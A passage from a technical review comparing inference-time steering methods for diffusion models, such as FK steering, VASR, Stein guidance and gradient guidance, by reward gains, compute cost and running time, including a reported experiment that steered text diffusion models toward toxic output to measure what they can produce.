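| SD 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.372 | 0.888 | 1.006 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.871 | 1.236 | 1.298 |

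FK steering has the highest GenEval score on every model, but most of the improvement comes from having four samples to choose from. Best-of-four gains 7.8 points on SDXL and 10.7 on SD 2.1, and resampling adds another 1.4 and 1.2. As with PSP, leads this small could be chance on any one model, but are less likely to be chance on all of them. The gain in ImageReward is clearer, but the sampler uses that score for steering. On HPS, a preference score not used for steering, FK steering leads on three models and trails slightly on SD 1.5.

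Singhal and colleagues emphasise that SD 2.1 with FK steering beats SDXL, a model three times its size. Best-of-four sampling on SD 2.1 also beats a single SDXL sample, scoring 0.617 against 0.557. FK steering also adds to the benefit of fine-tuning, raising the GenEval score of a version of SDXL fine-tuned on human preferences from 0.581 to 0.676.

### Which potential works best

To compare the potentials, Singhal and colleagues averaged GenEval over all the particles instead of taking only the best one.

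| Potential | SD 2.1, k = 4 | SD 2.1, k = 8 | SDXL, k = 4 | SDXL, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.616 | 0.635 | 0.633 | 0.648 |
| Difference | 0.578 | 0.615 | 0.603 | 0.640 |
| Sum | 0.569 | 0.588 | 0.613 | 0.634 |

The max potential does best in every column, though on SDXL its lead over the difference potential shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.8 when the number of particles doubles. The researchers explain that a particle that reaches the top of ImageReward's range early can't improve further, so the difference potential gives it a low weight from then on. For example, a particle that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a potential of e³, while one that rises from 0.9 to 1.0 gets only e¹. This weighting is right when there are many particles, because earlier resampling has already copied the better one, but with four particles the sampler can easily lose it.

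The max potential counts the same high score again at every resampling. Before the final correction, it therefore selects much more strongly than the difference potential at the same λ, which may explain part of its lead. The max potential also leaves the particles less varied.

### Better intermediate rewards and rare targets

The benefit of a better intermediate reward is easiest to see when the target is rare. Singhal and colleagues steered two text diffusion models toward toxic language, as a developer might to find out what harmful text a model can produce. SSD-LM adds noise to continuous numbers that represent words, while MDLM is a discrete model that starts with every word hidden and fills them in. Without steering, a toxicity classifier flagged 0.4% of SSD-LM's texts and 0.3% of MDLM's. The table gives the share of texts flagged as toxic by the classifier used for steering and by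 a held-out one.

| Model and method, eight samples | Steering classifier | Held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM, best-of-eight | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| SSD-LM, FK, ordinary classifier | 25.0% | 29.7% |
| SSD-LM, FK, learned reward | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| MDLM, best-of-eight | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| MDLM, FK, four completions | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| MDLM, FK, 16 completions | 64.7% | 51.7% |

FK steering has a far larger advantage here than in the image tests. Best-of-eight succeeds only if one of eight independent texts happens to be toxic, whereas resampling can copy particles that show slight early signs of toxicity. The sampler also resampled 50 times, compared with five in the image tests.

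The learned reward is a classifier fine-tuned on noised versions of 26,000 toxic and 26,000 harmless texts to judge the original text from the denoised estimate. Completions take little computation with MDLM, because it can fill in all the hidden words at once by drawing each from its predicted probabilities, whereas an image model would have to run all its remaining steps. The learned reward and the completions both helped, but doubling the particles helped more. With SSD-LM, going from four particles to eight raised the toxic share from 8.4% to 25.0%, while using the learned reward with four particles raised it to 15.2%.

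On ImageNet, a learned reward raised the average probability of the intended class from 0.59 to 0.88 with the difference potential and from 0.65 to 0.88 with the max potential. The learned reward's gradient also guided the particles, so better resampling may account for only part of this gain.

FK steering's lead over best-of-N is again moderate when the reward measures text quality. With the language model GPT-2 supplying the reward, FK steering with four particles lowered SSD-LM's perplexity from 23.2 to 11.0, compared with 13.6 for best-of-four and 11.2 for best-of-eight. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model (here a larger GPT-2) predicts the text, so lower is better. MDLM's perplexity was 85.3 without steering, 49.0 with FK steering, 55.5 with best-of-four and 46.9 with best-of-eight.

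### Guided proposals and single-particle selection

FK steering includes two earlier samplers as special cases. The twisted diffusion sampler (TDS), which Wu and colleagues introduced, guides each particle with the gradient of the reward at the denoised estimate, as DPS does, and then corrects the errors of this guidance by resampling. If the guided sampler τ moves a particle from z_t to z_u, the weight is

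w = [p(z_u | z_t) / τ(z_u | z_t)] exp(λ(r_u − r_t))

where p is the original model's step distribution. The exponential is the difference potential. The ratio in front lowers the weight of steps that guidance made more likely than they are under the model. With exact guidance, every weight would be equal and a single particle would be enough. With approximate guidance, the particles still converge to the correct distribution as their number grows, under some regularity conditions. In tests on handwritten digits, two particles already improved on guidance alone. In protein design, TDS often outperformed a model trained specifically for the task, which was to build a protein around a given fragment.

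When both steps are Gaussian, the ratio has a simple form. If guidance shifts the mean by *a*, and the step's noise has a component ξ in the direction of that shift, both measured in standard deviations of the noise, then the logarithm of the ratio is −*a*ξ − *a*²/2. With *a* = 0.5, a particle's weight is multiplied by 0.54 if its noise pointed along the shift (ξ = 1) and by 1.45 if it pointed the opposite way (ξ = −1). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Approximation and Derivative Free Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models*, build their method, URGE, on this correction. Some earlier correction methods needed second derivatives of the reward, while URGE's weights reuse the guidance gradient and noise that the sampler has already computed. They prove that the two kinds of weight agree on average in the limit of small steps. They also note that the public code for FK steering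 leaves out the ratio. This makes no difference when the model itself proposes the steps, as in the main image tests, but it biases the result when a gradient guides them.

Soft value-based decoding (SVDD), the method of Li and colleagues, carries only one latent forward. At each step it draws M candidates for the next latent from the model, estimates the soft value V_soft of each, and selects one with probability proportional to exp(λV_soft). The value can come from a trained network or from the reward of the denoised estimate. Li and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 candidates and usually set λ to infinity, which makes SVDD best-of-M at every step. SVDD resembles dynamic CFG, except that its candidates differ in their noise instead of their guidance scale. SVDD takes about M times as long as ordinary sampling, or M times the memory if the candidates run in parallel.

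SVDD suits discrete models and rewards without gradients, but it can't return to an alternative it has dropped. FK steering keeps several alternatives for longer, at least until its particles collapse.

### Why particles collapse

Each resampling replaces some particles with copies of others, so after a few rounds all the particles may come from the same seed. This happens even without selection, though strong selection speeds it up. If four particles always had equal weights, any two would still have a 68% chance of sharing a seed after four rounds of independent draws.

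More frequent resampling can make the output less accurate. *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a one-dimensional example in which N particles are resampled after each of n steps. The error of the final distribution is proportional to n/N, so a sampler that resamples ten times as often needs ten times as many particles for the same accuracy. Each round of resampling adds random fluctuations to the population, and normalising the weights turns these fluctuations into bias.

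In *Interacting Particle Guidance for Sampling Reward-Tilted Generative Priors* (2026), Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues ran 256 particles without resampling on a 256-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. By the end, the ESS was between one and three, so nearly all the particles had negligible weight. The sampler therefore has to resample, move the particles in a way that keeps their weights equal, or correct each path separately. Papers from 2026 develop all three approaches.

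### Resampling with less randomness

FK steering draws each new particle independently, which statisticians call multinomial resampling. In the four-particle example, the best particle should get 2.91 copies on average but can get anything from none to four. VASR, the method of Shekhar and colleagues, uses systematic resampling, an older technique that keeps these numbers close to their averages:

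1. Place the particles end to end on a line, giving each a length equal to its expected number of copies.
2. Draw one random number U between 0 and 1.
3. Mark the points U, U + 1, U + 2 and so on, and copy a particle once for every mark that falls on its segment.

A particle's number of copies never differs from its average by more than one. If the four particles are placed on the line in order from best to worst, then in 91% of cases the best gets three copies and the second-best gets one. The second-best particle always survives, whereas independent draws lose it 29% of the time.

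VASR also changes how many copies each particle should get. The variance that arises after resampling is

Σ (w_i² / m_i) σ_i²

where w_i is the weight a particle carries from earlier steps, m_i its expected number of copies, and σ_i the spread of its possible final scores. For a fixed total, the sum is smallest when m_i is proportional to w_i σ_i. Nobody knows σ_i, so Shekhar and colleagues assume that it grows as the exponential of the intermediate reward. In a test with 1,000 particles, this allocation reduced their measure of the variance about eightfold compared with a rule that ignores the carried weights.

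When steering an unconditional CIFAR-10 model toward each of the ten classes with a budget of a million network evaluations, VASR reached an FID of 0.132, compared with 0.241 for FK steering and 0.180 for diffusion tree sampling, which searches a tree of possible continuations. These FIDs are on a different scale from those given earlier. The classifier's average score for the intended class was about the same with VASR as with FK steering, so VASR mainly made the images more representative of the class.

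These experiments used populations of a thousand or more, and the benefit may be smaller with four particles. For Stable Diffusion, Shekhar and colleagues replaced plain VASR with a variant, VASR-MAX, because they considered the intermediate rewards too noisy. VASR-MAX gives the extra copies to the highest-scoring particle. (They describe giving it all the copies, but their algorithm redirects only the duplicates.) This variant loses the convergence guarantee, and its stronger selection preserves less variety. On the DrawBench prompts it reached up to 1.6 times the ImageReward of FK steering. Both methods used λ = 1 instead of the 10 that Singhal and colleagues chose, so FK steering may not have been at its best.

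### Moving particles instead of reweighting them

Interacting particle guidance (IPG) tries to keep the weights equal so that the sampler never has to resample. Suppose that a particle's log weight would grow at a rate g as sampling proceeds. Ordinary SMC lets the weights diverge and then copies the heavy particles. IPG adds a velocity u that carries particles toward the regions where weights would otherwise grow. If p_t is the tilted distribution at time t, the ideal velocity satisfies

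∇ · (p_t u) = −p_t (g − E[g])

The left side is the rate at which probability flows out of a region. Where g is above average, the right side is negative, so probability flows in at exactly the rate at which the weights would have grown. Kalaivanan and colleagues approximate u as a sum of contributions from all the particles, which they find by solving one small system of equations at each step. For 16 particles, this takes almost no extra time.

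On the Gaussian mixture, the error in the mean was 0.84 with IPG and 3.69 with Feynman–Kac correctors, an SMC method that resampled at every step. Both methods were also tested on reconstructing 15 protein structures from measured distances between their parts. Distances don't determine how a protein is rotated, so the 16 particles should have had random orientations, about 126 degrees apart on average. The average difference was 122 degrees with IPG and 0.6 degrees with the SMC method. IPG produced at least one usable structure for 13 of the 15 proteins, and the SMC method did so for seven. The average particle was about equally accurate with both methods, so IPG's advantage came from having 16 different attempts.

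The comparison may overstate the problem for FK steering, which resamples only a few times. IPG also requires the reward's gradient and a continuous latent, so it loses some of the original advantages of particle methods. Kalaivanan and colleagues warn that IPG may fail to move particles between widely separated groups of good samples when the reward's gradient is weak, and they don't test it on text-to-image models.

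### Stein guidance: correcting whole paths

Zhu and colleagues avoid shared ancestors by generating each path independently. Their Stein guidance is for models with Gaussian noise, not discrete ones. At each step it works as follows:

1. Draw a noise vector and make two candidates for the next latent, one that adds the noise and one that subtracts it.
2. Estimate the value H of each candidate, where H stands for exp(λV_soft).
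3. Choose between them with probabilities proportional to H.

If the two values are 1.2 and 0.8, the sampler picks the better candidate 60% of the time, so on average it moves 0.2 times the noise vector toward the better candidate. Averaged over many noise vectors, this approximates a step along the gradient of log H, although the sampler doesn't compute a gradient.

The estimated values are imperfect, so the method also gives each finished path a correction weight R. At every step, it divides the average value of the two candidates by the value of the latent they came from, and R is the product of these ratios. With exact values and small steps, every ratio would be close to 1. The sampler keeps one path, repeatedly generates a new one, and switches to it with probability min(1, R_new / R_old). This rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, gradually brings the output closer to the tilted distribution.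 Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of repeats needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of steps, provided the value estimates are smooth and stay within fixed positive bounds.

A test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, measured how far the distribution of the critic's scores was from its target, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the strongest tilt, the distance was 0.113 with Stein guidance and 32 paths, 0.182 with FK steering and 32 particles, and 0.298 with SVDD and 32 candidates. Without the path correction, the distance for Stein guidance was 0.404, so most of its accuracy comes from accepting and rejecting whole paths.

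The image test is less convincing. It used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 40 prompts that each ask for two objects.

| Method | CLIP score | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FK steering, four particles | 0.288 | 0.258 | 0.349 |
| SVDD, four candidates | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.010 |
| URGE, four particles | 0.286 | 0.250 | 0.572 |
| Stein guidance, two candidates | 0.296 | 0.262 | 0.829 |
| Stein guidance, four candidates | 0.293 | 0.260 | 0.345 |

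Stein guidance generated 11 complete paths for each image, with two or four candidates at each step, while FK steering and URGE generated four paths. If scoring a candidate takes one run of the network, Stein guidance with two candidates used about 2,200 runs per image and FK steering about 400. Stein guidance with four candidates used more computation than with two but had a much lower ImageReward, which suggests that 40 prompts are too few for a reliable ranking.

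### Choosing the starting particles

Resampling can only copy particles that already exist. In *Ψ-Sampler*, Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025) argue that most SMC samplers start badly because they draw their seeds without regard to the reward. Later steps can't easily correct this, because the sampler adds less and less noise and the particles can no longer move between different layouts.

Ψ-Sampler therefore searches among the seeds (pure-noise latents) before denoising begins. It scores a seed's denoised estimate and draws seeds from the noise distribution reweighted by the exponential of this score. To draw them, it repeatedly changes a seed using the reward's gradient and fresh noise, and accepts or rejects each change. A seed for FLUX has 65,536 numbers, and in so many dimensions ordinary versions of this method reject almost every change, so Ψ-Sampler uses a variant that keeps the acceptance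 rate high.

SMC earned higher rewards with these seeds than with random ones on tasks that specified where objects should be, how many there should be, or how attractive the image should look. Drawing many seeds and keeping those with the best first estimates also helped, though less. Both methods need an informative estimate after a single run of the network. Yoon and colleagues expect such estimates mainly from recent models trained to produce clear ones from the first steps. On older models, the first estimate is too blurred for its score to be very informative about the seed.

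## What each method costs and which does better at equal compute

Steering methods add different kinds of computation. Best-of-N and particle methods run the diffusion network more times, gradient guidance adds backward passes, and some methods decode and score an image at almost every step. To compare them, it helps to count the arithmetic each would need on the same model.

### Counting operations on one model

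Papalampidi and colleagues list the floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) for each part of their larger Stable Diffusion variant and for generating a whole image.

| Operation | Billions of FLOPs |
|---|---|
| One denoising step | 2,280 |
| Decoding one latent | 1,489 |
| Scoring one latent with the latent alignment evaluator | 5 |
| Scoring one decoded image with an ordinary CLIP model | 22 |
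| Whole image, ordinary sampling | 115,489 |
| Whole image, dynamic CFG with the latent evaluator | 116,739 |
| Whole image, dynamic CFG with the pixel evaluator | 493,239 |

The totals imply 50 denoising steps, five candidates evaluated at each step, and one decoding at the end. The denoising and final decoding come to 50 × 2,280 + 1,489 = 115,489. Evaluating the 250 candidates adds 250 × 5 = 1,250 with the latent evaluator and 250 × (1,489 + 22) = 377,750 with the pixel evaluator.

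The latent evaluator therefore adds about 1%, matching the paper's figure. The pixel evaluator adds 327% (the paper gives 400%), bringing the total to 4.3 times the baseline. Nearly all of the increase comes from decoding, since running the ordinary CLIP model 250 times would add only 5%.

These percentages depend on the size of the generator and the number of candidates. A denoising step of the smaller variant takes 875 billion FLOPs, so the same latent evaluator would add 3%, and the pixel evaluator would bring the total to 9.3 times the baseline. Searching 24 scales, as on Imagen 3, would add 5% on the larger variant.

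The paper doesn't specify whether its figure of 2,280 for a denoising step includes both CFG predictions. If it includes only one, a full step takes twice as much compute, and the pixel evaluator multiplies the total by 2.6 instead of 4.3.

### The same count for other methods

The next table extends the count to other methods, in multiples of ordinary sampling. The totals are this report's own calculations from DeepMind's compute figures for each component, not published measurements. They assume 50 steps and a backward pass that takes twice as many operations as a forward pass.

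| Method | Larger variant | Smaller variant |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance with the gradient of the small latent evaluator | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Dynamic CFG, five scales, latent evaluator | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Four seeds cut to one at 25%, decoded estimates | 1.79 | 1.86 |
| Guidance with the gradient of a critic as large as the generator | 3.96 | 3.90 |
| Best-of-four | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| FK steering, four particles, four decoded scorings each before the end | 4.21 | 4.54 |
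| Dynamic CFG, five scales, pixel evaluator | 4.27 | 9.35 |
| DPS | 4.94 | 7.94 |

Early rejection uses 1.75 samples' worth of compute for denoising and the rest for decoding the four estimates. With the latent evaluator, the total on the larger variant is 1.74 samples' worth. Each DPS step involves denoising, decoding and scoring, which together take 3,791 billion FLOPs in the forward pass and twice that in the backward pass.

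The factor of two comes from training, where the backward pass computes gradients for both the network's weights and its inputs. Guidance needs only the input gradient, so in theory its backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass. DPS would then take 3.3 times as much compute as ordinary sampling on the larger variant, and a generator-sized critic would take 3.0 times as much. The measured times below fit the factor of two better.

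Gradient guidance works on a single sample, but the table shows that this saves computation, as supporters claim, only when the evaluator is small. One DPS sample takes more arithmetic than four ordinary samples, and one sample guided by a critic as large as the generator takes about as much as four.

### What the extra computation buys on DeepMind's model

DeepMind tested several of these methods on the larger variant with the Gecko prompts, so their gains can be compared with their costs. The selection tests started from a baseline of 42.9 and the guidance tests from 43.8, so differences of about a point between rows mean little. The cost of gradient guidance is calculated on the assumption that it used the small latent evaluator.

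| Method | Cost | Gain in Gecko score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance, alignment | 1.01 | 2.3 |
| Dynamic CFG, adaptive weights | 1.01 | 3.4 |
| Four seeds cut to one at 25%, latent CLIP | 1.74 | 3.0 |
| Four seeds cut to one at 25%, pixel CLIP | 1.79 | 4.2 |
| Four seeds cut to one at 50%, pixel CLIP | 2.53 | 6.0 |
| Best-of-four, pixel CLIP | 4.00 | 5.7 |

Dynamic CFG gains the most per unit of added computation, achieving 60% of the gain of best-of-four with 1% more computation instead of 300%. If a user has enough computation for two and a half samples, rejecting seeds halfway works better, and finishing all four seeds adds no measurable gain. Raters of Imagen 3 images had no clear preference between dynamic CFG and FK steering with four particles, although FK steering needs about four times the computation.

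Dynamic CFG had an advantage in this test because its search also used the discriminator and adaptive weights, while the selection tests used a single CLIP score. The gains might partly add up. With a budget of 1.8, a sampler could cut four seeds to one and also choose the guidance scale at every step. The researchers don't report testing this combination.

### What NFE leaves out

With 50 steps and CFG, ordinary sampling, dynamic CFG and DPS each take 100 function evaluations (NFE), although DPS takes about five times as much arithmetic as the others. NFE excludes backward passes and decoding, so it understates the compute that gradient methods and pixel evaluators use.

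FLOPs are a better measure but leave out memory. To compute a gradient, a GPU must store the intermediate results of the forward pass or recompute them. Storing them can make a method impossible to run on a small GPU, and on a large one it takes up memory that could have held more samples.

Methods that use equal compute can still differ in how long the user waits. Best-of-N can run each seed on a different GPU, so the user waits barely longer than for one image. Particles can also run on separate GPUs, and they have to exchange scores only at the resampling points. Gradient guidance is harder to spread over several GPUs because its extra work has to finish before the next denoising step can start.

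Training the evaluator also takes computation, so it saves time overall only if it is used for many images. StitchVM's training for 1024×1024-pixel images takes 24 to 32 hours on one GPU. By Kim's timings, guiding an SD 3.5 Medium image with StitchVM takes 37 seconds less than with DPS, which recovers the training time after roughly 2,400 to 3,100 images. VaLoP-Fast's head takes four hours to train and saves 15 seconds per image compared with VaLoP, so it recovers its training time after about 1,000 images. Adding a reward requires another half-day of fitting, which takes about 2,900 more images to recover. A public image service can easily generate that many, but a person who wants ten pictures with an unusual reward would not recover the training time.

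### Measured times for gradients and particles

Singhal and colleagues compared gradient guidance and FK steering on SD 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward. This is one of the few tests that report times for both methods.

| Method | Time | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 2.4 s | 0.44 | 0.187 | 0.245 |
| Gradient guidance, one sample | 20 s | 0.45 | 0.668 | 0.245 |
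| FK steering, four particles | 8.1 s | 0.54 | 0.898 | 0.263 |
| FK steering with gradient guidance, four particles | 55 s | 0.56 | 1.290 | 0.268 |

Gradient guidance took 8.3 times as long as ordinary sampling. DeepMind's compute figures for each component imply a factor of about 8 for a generator of this size with 100 steps, if the backward pass uses twice as much compute as the forward pass. The guided sample scored much higher on ImageReward but barely higher on GenEval and no higher on HPS, neither of which the sampler used.

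Generating four ordinary samples took 7.3 seconds, and keeping the best gave a GenEval score of 0.524 and an ImageReward of 0.737. Best-of-four therefore beat gradient guidance, even on the reward used for steering, in just over a third of the time. In 20 seconds, the same GPU could generate about 11 ordinary samples. For this model, reward and kind of gradient, selection is clearly a better use of the time than guidance.

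Combining gradients with particles gives the best scores, but it took almost seven times as long as FK steering alone. In the 55 seconds the combined method took, FK steering could run about 27 particles. With eight particles, which would take roughly 16 seconds, FK steering's average particle had a GenEval score of 0.561, matching the combined method's 0.56. The combined method may still be ahead on ImageReward, but without a run at equal time, it's unclear whether the gradients are worth the extra compute.

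The researchers also timed FK steering on larger models, using an A100 GPU.

| Model | One sample | Four samples | FK, four particles | FK, four particles on two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 and 1.5 | 2.4 s | 7.3 s | 8.1 s | 5.0 s |
| SD 2.1 | 4.6 s | 15.6 s | 17.4 s | 9.1 s |
| SDXL | 11.5 s | 42.3 s | 43.5 s | 21.7 s |

Four samples take less than four times as long as one, probably because a GPU processes several samples at once more efficiently. The advantage is smaller on SDXL, which keeps the GPU busier. FK steering takes 11 to 12% longer than drawing four independent samples on the two smaller models, and 3% longer on SDXL, where decoding and scoring make up less of the work.

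On one GPU, SD 2.1 with FK steering gets a higher GenEval score than a single SDXL sample but takes about 50% longer, 17.4 seconds against 11.5. Singhal and colleagues state that it outperforms SDXL in less time, but their 9.1-second figure for FK steering comes from two GPUs, while SDXL ran on one.

FK steering and PSP are both designed to improve on best-of-four with nearly the same computation, and they report similar gains. On SD 1.5 and SDXL, both add between 1.4 and 3.2 GenEval points for 3 to 13% more time. The two teams used different baselines and GPUs, so these figures don't establish which method is better.

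### Cheaper and better gradients

The SD 1.5 test used the most computationally demanding kind of gradient, which passes through the generator, the decoder and the reward model. Later methods are less demanding. Kim measured the time and peak memory for one 1024×1024-pixel image on an H100 GPU.

| Method | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 54.5 s, 43.9 GB | 83.5 s, 66.6 GB | 43.6 s, 41.7 GB |
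| StitchVM | 17.8 s, 18.9 GB | 36.8 s, 34.9 GB | 9.9 s, 32.2 GB |
| VaLoP | 30.4 s, 24.6 GB | 61.6 s, 52.2 GB | 28.6 s, 33.8 GB |
| VaLoP-Fast | 15.4 s, 18.6 GB | 31.1 s, 34.7 GB | 8.6 s, 31.0 GB |

DPS takes 2.7 to 5.1 times as long as VaLoP-Fast and would not fit on a 40 GB GPU with any of the three generators. VaLoP is faster than DPS because its backward pass skips the decoder and the pixel reward model.

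The table doesn't give times for unguided sampling, which makes a comparison with best-of-N difficult. But VaLoP-Fast does everything ordinary sampling does and more, so an unguided image must take less time. One VaLoP image therefore takes at least twice as long as an unguided one on the SD 3.5 models and more than three times as long on FLUX. A DPS image on SD 3.5 Medium takes at least 3.5 times as long as an unguided one.

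Since VaLoP is slower than StitchVM, a user could instead run StitchVM with more seeds and keep the best image. A rough calculation suggests that, for similar compute time, this would nearly match VaLoP on FLUX but not on SD 3.5 Medium. Kim's average HPSv2 score over 200 prompts varies by about 0.001 between seeds, so the score of a single image varies by about 0.001 × √200 = 0.014 between seeds for the same prompt. On SD 3.5 Medium, the better of two StitchVM images would score about 0.374, while one VaLoP image scores 0.382 and takes slightly less time than the two. On FLUX, three StitchVM images take about as long as one VaLoP image. If scores vary as much there, the best of the three would score about 0.326, compared with VaLoP's 0.328. VaLoP-Fast scores higher than both on FLUX, with 0.333 in 8.6 seconds.

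Selection alone probably cannot reach these scores. Unguided SD 3.5 Medium images average 0.286, so by the same calculation the best of 16 would score about 0.311, well below the 0.361 that DPS reaches with one sample.

The advantage disappears on GenEval, a score that neither method uses for steering. On SD 3.5 Large, guidance toward HPSv2 with VaLoP raised GenEval from 0.721 to 0.755. In Guimarães and Perona's tests on the same model, best-of-four with ImageReward raised it from 0.713 to 0.747, the same 3.4-point gain. StitchVM lowered GenEval from 0.721 to 0.662, and DPS lowered it slightly, to 0.715. Which method appears better at equal compute can therefore depend on the evaluation score.

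### Critic guidance and best-of-N

A test from May 2026 compares guidance and selection directly. Liang and colleagues took generators that they had already fine-tuned with reinforcement learning and steered them with the critics from that training. They tested four methods with HPSv2.1 as the reward:

- best-of-n
- a particle method with n particles
- critic guidance on a single sample
- critic guidance on n samples, keeping the best

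One guided sample scored higher than best-of-n on SD 1.5. On SD 3.5 Medium, it scored lower than best-of-n but higher than the particle method. Guidance combined with best-of-n did best on both models. With CLIP and PickScore as rewards, critic guidance again improved on best-of-n.

Liang and colleagues describe these as comparisons under the same sampling budget per prompt. They also say guidance takes n times less computation because it generates one sample instead of n. These statements contradict each other, and neither includes the critic's computation. Their text doesn't give a value for n, so readers can't work out the ratio.

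The critic is a converted copy of the diffusion model, so running it takes about as much computation as running the generator. The tests used no CFG, so each step needs one generator pass. Guidance adds a forward pass through the critic and a backward pass that takes as much computation as one or two more forward passes. With 50 steps on SD 1.5, one guided sample takes the equivalent of 150 to 200 generator passes and best-of-n takes 50n, so they use equal compute when n is 3 or 4. Guidance beat best-of-n on SD 1.5. It did so at roughly equal compute if n was 4, with about half the compute if n was 8, and with more compute if n was 2.

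Critic guidance with best-of-n takes three to four times as much computation as best-of-n alone. The fair comparison would be with best-of-3n or best-of-4n, which Liang and colleagues don't report. Their conclusion that guidance and selection complement each other is plausible, but the test shows only that doing both is better than doing one of them.

The results may also be specific to fine-tuned generators. Best-of-n depends on varied samples, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce that variety. Liang and colleagues observe that training on preference rewards can make images converge on a few styles and colours. The critic also learned from the same generator's images throughout fine-tuning, which on SD 1.5 took 300 rounds of 3,840 images, or 1.15 million in all. An evaluator trained separately for an unmodified generator may give a less accurate gradient.

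The weak result for particles deserves little weight. The particle method resampled after every step, 40 or 50 times per image compared with five for FK steering, so it probably kept few distinct particles. The samplers were DDIM and Euler, which are usually deterministic, so copies of the same particle may not have diverged much. The method's description includes a noise term but not its size.

Kim's robot experiments come closer to a comparison at equal waiting time. With the SmolVLA controller on the LIBERO tasks, using the critic to choose the best of several candidate actions took 0.463 seconds per decision and raised the average success rate from 61.4% to 63.0%. Guidance with VaLoP-Fast took 0.460 seconds and reached 67.0%. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks with a different controller, the controller alone succeeded 44.6% of the time. Selection reached 46.7% in 0.250 seconds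 per decision, and VaLoP-Fast reached 47.4% in 0.240 seconds. Guidance therefore has a clear lead on LIBERO and a negligible one on RoboCasa. VaLoP-Fast also needs a head trained for each task. Without that head, VaLoP took 2.05 seconds per decision on SmolVLA, more than four times as long as selection.

### Mixing gradients with sampling

Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025), in *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, combine the two approaches throughout sampling. Their method, UniCoDe, extends Controlled Denoising (CoDe), which denoises N samples side by side, scores their denoised estimates every few steps and continues from copies of the best one. UniCoDe adds gradient guidance between these selections:

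1. Denoise four samples side by side.
2. Every two to five steps, depending on the task, compute the gradient of the reward at each sample's denoised estimate and move the latent along it.
3. Every five steps, score the denoised estimates and copy the best sample, or draw new samples with probabilities that rise with the reward.

The gradients are meant to reduce the number of samples selection needs. They also let each sample improve in its own way before the next comparison.

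Goyal and colleagues tested the method on SD 1.5 with 500 steps. The table gives each reward relative to the unsteered model, with relative time in brackets. UniCoDe used four samples and always copied the best one.

| Reward | CoDe, 4 samples | CoDe, 40 samples | UniCoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 1.054 (5.7) | 1.107 (51.2) | 1.116 (13.5) |
| Aesthetic score | 1.08 (21.7) | 1.19 (179.8) | 1.60 (36.5) |
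| Small file size | 1.68 (5.0) | 3.22 (45.8) | 3.22 (238.6) |

UniCoDe scored slightly higher on PickScore than CoDe with 40 samples, and took about a quarter of the time. In the same time, CoDe could use about ten samples. If its reward rises with the logarithm of the number of samples, it would score about 1.08, well below UniCoDe's 1.116. So the gradients are worth the extra compute here, at least when measured by the score that guides the sampler. On SD 2.1, UniCoDe's PickScore was 1.091 and CoDe's was 1.092 with 30 samples, but UniCoDe again took about a quarter of the time.

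The PickScore times also match the operation count. DeepMind's smaller variant is almost the same size as SD 1.5. Based on the compute its components need, with scoring every five steps and gradients every four, the count predicts 5.4 times the baseline for CoDe with four samples and 13.5 times for UniCoDe. The times for the aesthetic score are harder to explain. CoDe with four samples took 21.7 times as long as the baseline for the aesthetic score but only 5.7 times as long for PickScore, although both reward models use a CLIP model of the same size. Only the ratios within each row are safe to use.

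File size has no usable gradient, so UniCoDe estimated one by randomly changing the input and measuring the effect on the reward. This took so many trials that UniCoDe needed five times as long as CoDe with 40 samples to reach the same reward. Goyal and colleagues recommend sampling without gradients for rewards of this kind.

Adding selection to guidance also helped in their tests. FreeDoM, which guides a single sample, had a relative PickScore of 1.044, lower than even CoDe with four samples. But FreeDoM used 100 steps instead of 500, with ten rounds of optimisation at each guided step, and the comparison doesn't include its running time.

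Singhal and colleagues also tested a combination in their text experiments, in the toxicity test on SSD-LM, where they also tried reward gradients. The table gives the share of texts that the held-out classifier flagged and the texts' perplexity, a measure of fluency (lower is better).

| Method | Flagged as toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.2% | 23.2 |
| Gradient guidance, ordinary classifier, one sample | 22.6% | 40.3 |
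| Gradient guidance, learned reward, one sample | 40.3% | 43.3 |
| FK steering, learned reward, eight particles | 38.0% | 26.9 |
| FK steering with learned gradients, four particles | 56.3% | 36.0 |

One sample guided by the learned reward is toxic about as often as the output of eight resampled particles, but it is much less fluent. Combining gradients with four particles gives the highest rate of toxic text and better fluency than gradients alone. The learned reward makes a large difference to gradient guidance too. The experiment doesn't include running times, so it doesn't show which method is best at equal compute.

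### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would use the same generator, prompts and reward for every method, and the same sampler where possible. Particle methods need fresh noise to separate their copies, so if the other methods use a deterministic sampler, the test should also include best-of-N with the noisy one. Otherwise, a difference between samplers could be mistaken for a benefit of resampling.

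The compute budget should include every forward and backward pass through every network, as well as decoding. Running time measured on the same GPU would capture what this count misses, and peak memory should be reported with it. Methods with a variable number of steps, such as DiffRS and Ctrl-Z, need a cap on steps or a report of their slowest runs. Evaluator training is best reported separately, with the number of images needed before the method saves compute overall.

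On SD 1.5, for example, the methods could be compared at 20 seconds per prompt, which by Singhal and colleagues' timings is enough for one gradient-guided sample, 11 ordinary samples or FK steering with ten particles. At 55 seconds, guided FK steering with four particles could be compared with best-of-30 and with unguided FK steering with 27 particles. The comparison needs several time limits because the ranking can change between them. With less than twice the compute of an ordinary sample, best-of-N cannot finish a second seed, but dynamic CFG, early rejection and gradients from a small evaluator are all available.

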